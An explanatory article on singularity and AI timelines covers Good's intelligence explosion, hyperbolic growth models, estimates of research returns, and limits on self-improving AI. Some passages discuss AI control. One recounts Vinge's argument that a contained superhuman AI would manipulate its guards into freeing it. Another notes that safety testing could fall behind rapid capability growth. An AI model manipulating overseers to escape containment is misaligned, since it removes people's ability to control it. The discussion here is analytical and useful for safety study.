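# Technological Singularity Timelines and Whether Safety Can Keep Pace

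## What is a technological singularity?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes too fast for people to foresee or control. In the version most researchers now debate, artificial intelligence (AI) drives the change. Machines become good at designing machines, and each generation builds a better one in less time than the last. Other versions don't require intelligent machines. This is one reason two people can agree about what will happen and still give very different dates for "the singularity".

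An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. Forecasters often choose a milestone that would come before the singularity and be easier to recognise. A common choice is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Definitions differ, so a forecast date for AGI is of little use unless the forecaster says what would count. A later milestone is superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

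### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function stops having an ordinary value. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and is undefined at zero. The mathematician Ulam (1958) applied the word to history in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend and colleague. He recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on in the form people knew. The remark is a single sentence in a passage about von Neumann's habits of conversation, and it mentions neither a date nor thinking machines.

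Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, wrote in 1951 that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser (2012) includes this passage in a timeline of early arguments about the dangers of AI in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, proposed a mechanism. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

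Good's ultraintelligent machine is roughly what people now call a superintelligence, and the loop he described is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps make its own successors. Self-improvement is "full" when people no longer contribute. Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong. His argument shows that the machine could improve on human designs, but not that the next improvement would come more quickly than the last. The difficulty of finding improvements might grow faster than the machines' ability to find them.

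Good also wrote that someone would more likely than not build such a machine within the twentieth century, and he expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that IBM asked Good in 1960 to evaluate the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network, and that Good came to think such networks were as likely as conventional programming to lead to an intelligent machine. He was wrong about the date, but today's leading AI systems are neural networks.

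Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined von Neumann's term "singularity" with Good's idea of an ultraintelligent machine. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) observed that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He listed four ways to achieve it: a computer that "wakes up", a large computer network that does the same, people linked so closely to computers that the pair counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend largely on hardware, which had been improving steadily for decades, and he based his predicted date mainly on that trend.

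Charles Platt had remarked that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also explained how he might be wrong. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power, but a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assume. If they were right, the hardware of the day might have been ten billion times less powerful than the brain. In that case, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would start to level off in the early 2000s and the runaway might never come.

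The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known predictions. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Good's deadline passed at the end of the twentieth century. Vinge's predicted period has not yet ended, and Kurzweil's 2029 date falls near the end of it.

### Three meanings

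By the 2000s, "singularity" covered several incompatible ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

The core claim of Kurzweil's school, accelerating change, is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong form of the claim is that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a technology such as AI will arrive.

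The "event horizon" view of the singularity comes from Vernor Vinge. It holds that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and that the future will be different in kind once something smarter drives that progress. In its strong form, the view holds that no one can predict that future at all. Yudkowsky illustrated this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who could predict its moves would have to play chess at its level.

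The intelligence explosion is Good's idea, and Yudkowsky counted himself among its advocates. It describes a feedback loop in which smarter minds can make minds that are smarter still. In the strong form, the loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, where each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement leads to only 0.9 others, the process dies out after an average of ten improvements, including the first. At 1.1, the number of improvements grows until something outside the loop stops it.

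Yudkowsky complained that people mixed the three views together. Their core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like contradicts the event horizon claim that such a future is unpredictable. They also assume that progress will keep its old pace after much faster thinkers have taken charge of it. Kurzweil's two dates are open to the same objection. If human-level AI in 2029 sets off a chain reaction at the speed of electronics, the result would probably arrive well before 2045.

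Today's debate is about the intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, noted that people often use "the singularity" as another name for it, and Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) offer the two terms as alternatives. Recent work tends to drop the older word. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, for example, distinguishes explosions by whether better software alone can drive them or better chips are also needed. The intelligence explosion is a more practical meaning than an event horizon because it names a cause, AI that speeds up AI research, which researchers can look for before any explosion happens.

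People who accept the loop can still disagree about its speed. Takeoff is the period between AI that matches human researchers and AI far beyond them, and a takeoff is "fast" if it lasts months or less. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for example, has considered an intelligence explosion very likely but predicted a slow takeoff. A short timeline is also compatible with a slow takeoff, and a long timeline with a fast one.

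Public usage is much looser. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", but he described accelerating change, a single continuing exponential without a decisive tipping point. That could happen without an intelligence explosion, so his statement is weak evidence that one has begun.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

People often call any startling growth exponential. The distinction is worth some care here, because an exponential curve has no singularity anywhere on it.

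A quantity grows exponentially when its percentage growth rate, and so its doubling time, is constant. The equation is dN/dt = aN, where N is the quantity, t is time and a is a constant. The quantity gets very large but is finite on every date, so anyone who uses an exponential curve to date a singularity has to choose a threshold and explain why that one matters.

Hyperbolic growth happens when the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity, so that dN/dt = aN². Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 50 years, the next takes 25, then 12.5, and so on. These times add up to 100 years, so the quantity doubles infinitely many times before year 100. In the table, both quantities start at 1 and reach 2 in year 50. The hyperbolic one follows 100/(100 − t).

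| Year | Exponential (doubles every 50 years) | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 75 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 90 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 99 | 3.9 | 100 |
| 100 | 4 | no value |
| 110 | 4.6 | −10 |

Over the first fifty years, the two curves differ by at most about 6 per cent, so an observer in year 50 with real, noisy data would struggle to tell which one the data followed. The last row shows that the formula still produces numbers after year 100, but these are meaningless.

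The most famous hyperbola of this kind had nothing to do with computers. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of the world's population from the time of Christ to 1958. Most animals face stiffer competition as their numbers grow. Humans, the three reasoned, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at providing for itself and grow faster. They let the growth rate rise with population and fitted the curve. It came out almost exactly hyperbolic:

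N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the calendar year. The formula differs from the population estimates by only about 7 per cent on average over two thousand years. At t = 2026.87 the denominator reaches zero and the predicted population becomes infinite. That is Friday, 13 November 2026, and the three put the day in their title. Their margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the exact day was at least partly a joke.

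For a long time the formula did well. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 paper was called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the population was still above the formula's figure at the halfway point in 1994. But the growth rate in the formula rises every year, from 3 per cent in 1994 to 9 per cent in 2016. Actual growth started to fall behind the curve around 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), and the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. The formula gives about 205 billion people for the start of 2026. The actual population on the predicted day was about 8.3 billion, according to Geekweek's Polish news report *Data końca świata 2026. Czy prognoza fizyka była błędna?* (2026), which also says the United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in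 2084.

The model left out finite resources, and *End of the world in 2026?*, a physics blog post, attributes its failure to that omission. But the model would have failed even with unlimited food. One year before the end, the formula requires the population to grow at about 99 per cent a year, faster than births could achieve even if every woman on Earth were continuously pregnant. Growth fell below the formula's curve decades before reaching that limit, as families had fewer children. Until then, the assumption that more people means faster growth had held well enough for two millennia.

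A singularity in any formula marks the point by which the model must have broken down, because no real population, economy or computer becomes infinite. Growth may fade early, as it did here, or it may continue through many more doublings before it meets a limit. A good hyperbolic fit to the past is therefore not much evidence for an explosion. It is just as weak to argue that nothing dramatic can happen because infinity is impossible, since the hyperbolic quantity in the table already reaches 100 a year before the singularity.

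In *1960*, an essay on von Foerster's equation, Alexander (2019) describes a loop in which more people produce more technology, which in turn supports more people. Slower population growth broke that loop. He argues that AI might restore it, because money could then produce researchers without the need for more people.

### The condition that Good attached

Good's 1965 paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Its passage about the intelligence explosion ends with his best-known line, that the first such machine is the last invention people ever need to make. Barrat points out that writers who quote the line often cut off its second half, where Good adds the condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

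In a lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) had already described an "explosion" that could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He told his audience that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. This is an early statement of what researchers now call alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

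The 1959 version of the advice is better than the 1965 version. In the first, people had to give the machine its aim, but by 1965 Good hoped the machine would explain how to control it. That plan is circular, because there is no reason to expect honest instructions from a machine that is not already docile, and people who do not yet know how to control it may be unable to check them. At least some of the work on control therefore has to come before the machine.

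Vinge doubted that superhuman machines could be controlled at all. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed keeping them behind physical barriers or strict rules and examining their results before using them. Vinge replied that a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his guards would eventually talk his way out with "helpful advice". He also argued that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the unrestricted one. This second objection applies even to machines that are not superhuman, wherever safety measures (alignment methods, testing, monitoring, security and the rules that require them) slow a developer down or reduce its system's performance and a rival can skip them.

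The time that safety testing takes would be a much bigger problem in an intelligence explosion. Suppose AI capability followed the hyperbolic column of the table and a thorough safety test took one year. In year 50, the next doubling is 25 years away, so the testers finish 24 years before it. In year 99, the next doubling takes six months, so the system is out of date halfway through its test. Unless the testers find a way to work faster, they never catch up.

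## Why might AI progress feed on itself?

The testers fall behind because each doubling comes sooner than the last. Good took this acceleration for granted, but later writers have tried to work out when it would happen, first with a philosophical argument and more recently with equations economists use to study research.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers set out a careful version of Good's argument in 2010. It has three premises:

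1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, meaning AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI before about 2040, although he thought it more likely than not by 2100. Someone can therefore accept the whole argument and still reject a short timeline.

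Each premise also includes the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples are a nuclear war, a lack of interest, and a deliberate decision to prevent the research. Chalmers defined the term narrowly because if it covered everything that might prevent a singularity, the conclusion would be almost empty. If the machines ran out of possible improvements, for instance, that would not count as a defeater, and the argument would have failed.

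He gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain is a physical machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. Whether AI can then go beyond human level depends on the method used to reach it. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to make it produce ever cleverer children, and a perfect simulation of a brain might be just as hard to improve. With machine learning, developers can usually improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading systems all come from machine learning, so the premise that AI can go beyond human level looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

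The last step depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine that is more intelligent than they are by some margin. If the thesis holds, that machine can build another that exceeds it by at least the same margin, and so on until the gains add up to superintelligence.

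The thesis could easily be false. If a 10 per cent gain in intelligence allows only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the machines keep improving but never get more than about 21 per cent beyond the starting point. Yudkowsky's chain reaction fizzles out in the same way when each improvement leads to only 0.9 further improvements. Intelligence might also have a ceiling, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Chalmers replies that the thesis does not have to hold for ever, because a hundred steps might be enough. Whether it holds for that many is an empirical question.

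Intelligence is also hard to measure. Steps that look equal on one scale shrink on another, such as a logarithmic one. Chalmers therefore restates the argument without referring to intelligence. The new version needs some capacity that helps to create more of itself, such as programming ability, and another capacity that people care about and that rises with it. The ability to do science might well rise with programming ability, but he is less confident about wisdom, so an explosion in one ability would not have to be an explosion in all of them.

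### The arithmetic of the loop

Economists have a way to make the proportionality thesis precise. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces several recent models to a theory of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, in which new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. In the simplest version, A is software efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI does with a fixed amount of computing power. R is all the research that people or machines have so far put into improving it. With both starting at 1, the model assumes that

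A = R^r

The exponent r is the returns to research. It is the number of times that A doubles when R doubles.

Now suppose AI does all of the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many automated researchers, so research accumulates in proportion to A:

dR/dt = kA

where t is time and k is a constant. To double A, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of A therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the doubling before it. But there are now twice as many researchers to do that work, so the time needed changes by a factor of

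2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is greater than 1, this factor is less than 1 and the doublings get shorter. If r is less than 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the number of researchers, and the doublings get longer. At exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. The table shows how much r matters when the first doubling takes six months.

| r | 2nd doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | All ten doublings |
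|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 20 months | 87 months | 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 1.5 months | 8 days | 20 months |

At r = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 20.5 months, when the formula reaches its singularity. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the one before, so there is no runaway.

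The returns to research determine whether progress speeds up, but not its initial speed. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, expect progress to jump to a much higher speed as soon as AI can do all the work of AI research. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so after training, a developer can use the same chips to run many copies. They estimated that this number was probably in the hundreds of thousands in 2025 and would reach many millions within a few years. As a rough guess, such a workforce might cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two months.

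This jump could be smaller at first. Eth and Davidson note that early systems might have to compute for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, so ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. But the jump matters even when r is low. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling of efficiency takes one month, efficiency would still grow a thousandfold, or ten doublings, in about four and a half years without any runaway.

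### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software efficiency and total research input grew in the past, though both rates are hard to measure. If efficiency doubled every six months while input doubled every year, then efficiency doubled twice for each doubling of input, and r was 2.

For the first, Eth and Davidson gathered studies of how quickly the computing power needed for a given result had fallen. For image recognition, OpenAI found that training efficiency doubled every 16 months, while the research group Epoch AI found that it doubled every 9. A rougher analysis of programs that play Go gave 4 months. Epoch's estimate for language models was 8 months, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14, but it left out improvements that developers make after the main training. The cost of running a language model of fixed quality had halved about every 3.6 months, though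 part of that came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on 6 months, roughly midway between the two language-model figures.

They measured research input by the number of people working in the field and concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which puts r above 1. The result depends heavily on the choice of field. In a study of algorithms of all kinds, close to half of the classes had hardly improved over several decades.

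Other estimates of r are also uncertain. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, use a central value of 1.39 from a September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and colleagues. That working paper also cites an estimate with a 90 per cent range from 0.73 to 2.09. The top and bottom rows of the table are close to the ends of that range, so the data are still consistent with both a runaway that is over in 20 months and a slowdown that lasts for decades. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe earlier evidence as imperfect and mixed, and argue that a shortage of computing power for experiments could stop the runaway even if r is above 1.

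Estimates of r could be too low or too high. Measuring efficiency leaves out new abilities, which Eth and Davidson consider much more important than doing old tasks more efficiently, and this would make r too low. But researchers also gained a great deal of computing power over the same years, so an estimate that attributes all their progress to their growing numbers would put r too high.

The value of r alone doesn't determine how fast the runaway would be. The table assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect a smaller gain, because people who work in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. The central figures that Li and colleagues take from the working paper imply a larger gain, with twice as many researchers making progress about 2.6 times as fast. With those figures and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the entire runaway lasts 19 months.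 Under the table's assumption, with the same r and the same first doubling, it would last about 26 months. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden include diminishing returns to parallel work as a separate quantity, along with r, the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of software.

### Three loops at different speeds

The calculations so far hold hardware fixed. Forethought, which published the report by Eth and Davidson, distinguishes three feedback loops, and two of them involve chips:

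- **Software:** AI finds better algorithms, training methods and data, which make AI on the existing chips more capable.
- **Chip design:** AI designs better chips, which supply more computing power for AI.
- **Chip production:** AI helps to build more chips and the factories that make them.

The software loop gets the most attention because it doesn't need to wait for construction or manufacturing. Software efficiency has been doubling about every six months, according to Eth and Davidson, while the computation a dollar buys has doubled about every two years. Speed also varies widely within each loop. According to Ord, an AI system can rewrite its scaffold (the surrounding software that lets a model use tools or work in several steps) in seconds. A better method of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, takes months to pay off. A successor to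 the ultraviolet process that prints today's most advanced chips could take decades.

The fastest feedback loops will probably stop producing gains soonest. An agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold might make some progress, but Ord thinks it is very unlikely to take off if the underlying model stays the same.

The loops also reinforce one another, since the number of automated researchers depends on both the number of chips and the efficiency of the software. Software returns slightly below 1 would not produce runaway progress with a fixed number of chips, but they might if AI were also increasing the supply of chips, so Eth and Davidson think an intelligence explosion is more likely than their fixed-hardware analysis suggests.

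### Can infinitely many steps fit into a finite time?

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published a simple model of runaway progress in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed for every two years of work by researchers. Once the researchers are AI systems running on those computers, each doubling also doubles how fast they work. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and points out that it could happen without an intelligence explosion, because the machines become faster but not necessarily cleverer.

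Ord uses the model to show what a mathematical singularity requires. He calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time. If Tₙ is the length of the nth trip and ΔAₙ is the gain in capability from it, there is a singularity only when both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity.

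Solomonoff's model meets both conditions. Its generation times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years. If the computers start at speed 1, their gains in speed add up to 1 + 2 + 4 + …, which grows without limit.

Both conditions must hold, but how fast the loop gets shorter matters most. If the generation times are 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, they shrink towards zero but their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if capability A is multiplied by 2^A on every trip around the loop. If the times shrink very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, their sum is finite, and gains as small as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on are enough to produce a singularity.

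The time needed to put improvements into use is a serious reason to doubt that the singularity in the equations would literally happen. The equation dR/dt = kA assumes that every improvement takes effect immediately. In practice, someone has to train and deploy each new model, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time this takes can shrink towards zero. Li and colleagues proved that, in a version of the growth model with a fixed deployment delay, no value of r produces a singularity.

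A delay offers limited reassurance, however, because growth can still be very fast. With r = 1.39 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of efficiency (A) in that model eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. If efficiency had reached 10 times its original level, it would then reach 100 times, 10,000 times and 100 million times that level at intervals of about half a year.

Ord finds a more moderate path plausible, in which growth starts as an exponential at the pace of human researchers and speeds up as AI shortens the generation time. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth settles into a much steeper exponential, then levels off as the systems approach some limit. That would still be dangerous, because even if AI only made research ten times faster, the world would go through a decade of progress every year.

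It is also very hard to tell from data which kind of growth is under way. Ord shows that if monthly growth were 10 per cent, then 20, then 30, and kept rising at that pace, capability would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months. That is finite on every date, although the early growth might look like the start of a singularity.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a measure can become infinite when the ability behind it is still limited. For example, a machine that never makes mistakes has an infinite average time between failures. Ord gives the same warning about the time horizon, a popular measure from the evaluation group METR. The time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on one kind of task, not unlimited intelligence.

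### How precisely could anyone date it?

The growth equations treat research as a smooth process and give a single date for the singularity. Li and colleagues instead modeled separate improvements that arrive at random times and come more often as capability rises. This randomness can move the date a long way, but it doesn't change the threshold. In their model without a delay, a singularity always occurs when r is above 1 and never occurs when r is 1 or less.

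They worked out examples with r = 1.39 and an initial growth rate equivalent to a doubling every 4.5 months, and stressed that these are illustrations, not forecasts. The results depend on how large each improvement is. All times in the table are in months.

| Each improvement raises A by | Average time to the singularity | 90% range | Average time until an observer could detect acceleration | Average time left after that |
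|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

The date is fairly predictable when progress consists of many small improvements, because the early and late ones average out, but if progress depends on a few breakthroughs, a single early or late one can shift the date by months or years.

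Uncertainty about r is a bigger problem than luck. Li and colleagues fitted a bell-shaped curve to the logarithm of r for the range 0.73 to 2.09, which gives a 74 per cent chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait is 17 months, but there is a 15 per cent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 per cent chance of waiting more than ten. The average wait is infinite because values of r barely above 1 lead to enormous delays. A forecaster who relies on a model like this should therefore give a median and a range.

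Waiting for a clearer picture helps less than one might hope. If each improvement doubles A and r is known, the expected time left before the singularity is always about 4.2 times the current doubling time, with a 90 per cent range from 2.1 to 7.1 times. As the singularity approaches, this range narrows in months but stays just as wide relative to the expected time left. Li and colleagues calculate that a government that needs twelve months to prepare, and wants a 95 per cent chance of finishing in time, must begin while the doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. Their own example starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is already too late by that standard.

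The last two columns of the table come from a test in which an observer tries to tell accelerating progress from steady exponential growth, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error either way. If each improvement adds 1 per cent, the observer needs to see 130 improvements, but they arrive quickly and about 60 per cent of the expected time is still left. If each improvement doubles A, the observer needs only nine, but just 9 per cent of the expected time is left by then.

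Li and colleagues made the test as easy as they could for the observer, who knows the original pace of research and exactly how strong any acceleration would be, and sees every improvement when it happens. Real observers see papers, experiments and model releases, often before anyone has checked whether the results are correct.

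## What could stop the feedback?

Even correctly detecting that progress is accelerating would not show how long the acceleration will last. New ideas may become too hard to find, experiments may need more computing power than anyone has, and some of the work may require judgement that AI lacks. Some of these obstacles would rule out a singularity, while others would allow a fast takeoff or only delay one.

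### Ideas get harder to find

In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found that steady progress takes more and more research in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this result as a starting point for AI. In the best-known case, Moore's law, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

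The chip figures don't rule out a runaway. The 18-fold increase in research effort is just over four doublings. Over the same four decades or so, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, or about five times for each doubling of effort, so r, the returns to research, was about 5. If the number of chip designers had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, each doubling would have come sooner than the last.

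In the growth model, ideas already get harder to find, and progress still accelerates when r is above 1. Eth and Davidson could therefore accept diminishing returns and still conclude that the feedback might overcome them. Diminishing returns would stop the feedback only if ideas got harder to find faster than the research workforce grew.

Evidence about AI research often falls short of that. In 2026 the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress had cost more than the last. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, presents this as a reason to think an intelligence explosion is less likely. Taken alone, it is a weak reason, because the model also predicts a rising cost per unit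 of progress at r = 2.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, expects AI to improve itself without human help at some point, but doubts that this would set off an explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimated that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If a self-sustaining loop has a strength of 1, today's is at 0.1 to 0.2. In Yudkowsky's chain reaction, ten improvements made by people would then lead to one or two more in the next round, and the whole chain would add between 11 and 25 per cent to what people achieved.

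### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues also conclude that the loop is too weak today, but by a much smaller margin. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and follow a gain of one point around the loop:

1. A model that scores one point higher makes AI research more productive by some percentage.
2. More research produces more efficient algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so 15 per cent more research eventually gives about 15 per cent more efficiency.
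3. More efficient algorithms produce more capable models. Across past models, a 15 per cent increase in effective computing power has been worth about one ECI point.

The loop therefore sustains itself if a one-point gain raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. If switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive, Anthropic would have reached the threshold.

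No one has measured that percentage directly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers have since reported in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which works out at 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely too high. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The table shows the same calculation for each of these figures.

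| Total productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point | How much stronger the loop would need to be |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2.1% | 7 times |
| 2 times | 4.4% | 3.4 times |
| 4 times | 9% | 1.7 times |
| 9.4 times | 15% | already self-sustaining |

Naam's estimated shortfall of 5 to 10 times corresponds to a total gain of about 1.3 to 1.6 times. Anyone who thinks AI has made researchers about 1.5 times as productive will therefore get an estimate close to his, while someone who trusts the Anthropic survey will think the threshold is close. Coding productivity may also be the wrong measure, because coding is only part of research and faster engineers still have to wait for experiments.

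The other inputs are uncertain too. The estimate that efficiency triples each year covers only pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of a tenfold yearly improvement across the whole development process, which would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent gain. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore have grown much faster than threefold a year, which would mean that each unit of it achieves less and that the threshold is higher.

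A more basic problem is that these figures are averages over more than a year. Early models did almost nothing for AI research, and each recent point has probably been worth more than the one before, so the average could stay well below 15 per cent even after the latest models have passed that level. A weak loop is good evidence against a runaway that has already begun, but much weaker evidence against one that might begin in a year or two.

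Naam's other argument, about large numbers of AI agents, would also apply later. The growth equations treat a million copies of a model as a million researchers. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that parallel agents get through many problems faster but help much less with harder ones, where the gains from adding agents shrink quickly and may stop altogether. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts that more agents and computing power will bring more repetition and waste.

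This is a serious challenge to the equations. If extra copies mostly repeat one another's work, doubling software efficiency no longer amounts to doubling the research workforce. However, Naam compares experiments with theoretical models at 100 agents and then extrapolates both to a billion, and he acknowledges having less experimental data than he would like. The argument also leaves out the other benefit of better software, that each agent becomes more capable.

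### Experiments need computing power

An automated researcher can have an idea in seconds, but testing it may occupy thousands of chips for days. If AI multiplies the number of ideas and the number of chips stays the same, untested ideas will pile up. How much this slows the feedback depends on how well reasoning can replace experiments.

Economists often describe such a trade-off with a constant-elasticity production function. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

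F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here F is effective research effort, K is computing power for experiments, L is research labour (by people or AI) and ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 the two inputs are perfect substitutes. When ρ is negative they are complements, so a shortage of either limits F.

When K and L both equal 1, F is also 1. If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and F can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ). This ceiling is 2 when ρ = −1 and 2⁴, or 16, when ρ = −0.25.

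| AI labour | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.25 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 5.3 | 10 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 10.9 | 100 | about 3,200 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | no limit | no limit |

Even a ceiling of 16 would probably allow a large spurt rather than a fast takeoff to superintelligence, because the ceiling applies to the pace of research, and ideas keep getting harder to find. Suppose research effort has been tripling every year and r is 1, as in the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. Software efficiency then also triples every year. If AI labour suddenly became unlimited while computing power stayed fixed, a ceiling of 2 would allow efficiency to rise 3.2-fold in the first year, hardly more than usual. With a ceiling of 16, it would rise about 19-fold in the first year and then only double in the second. By the same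 conversion as before, a 19-fold rise equals about 19 ECI points, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8.

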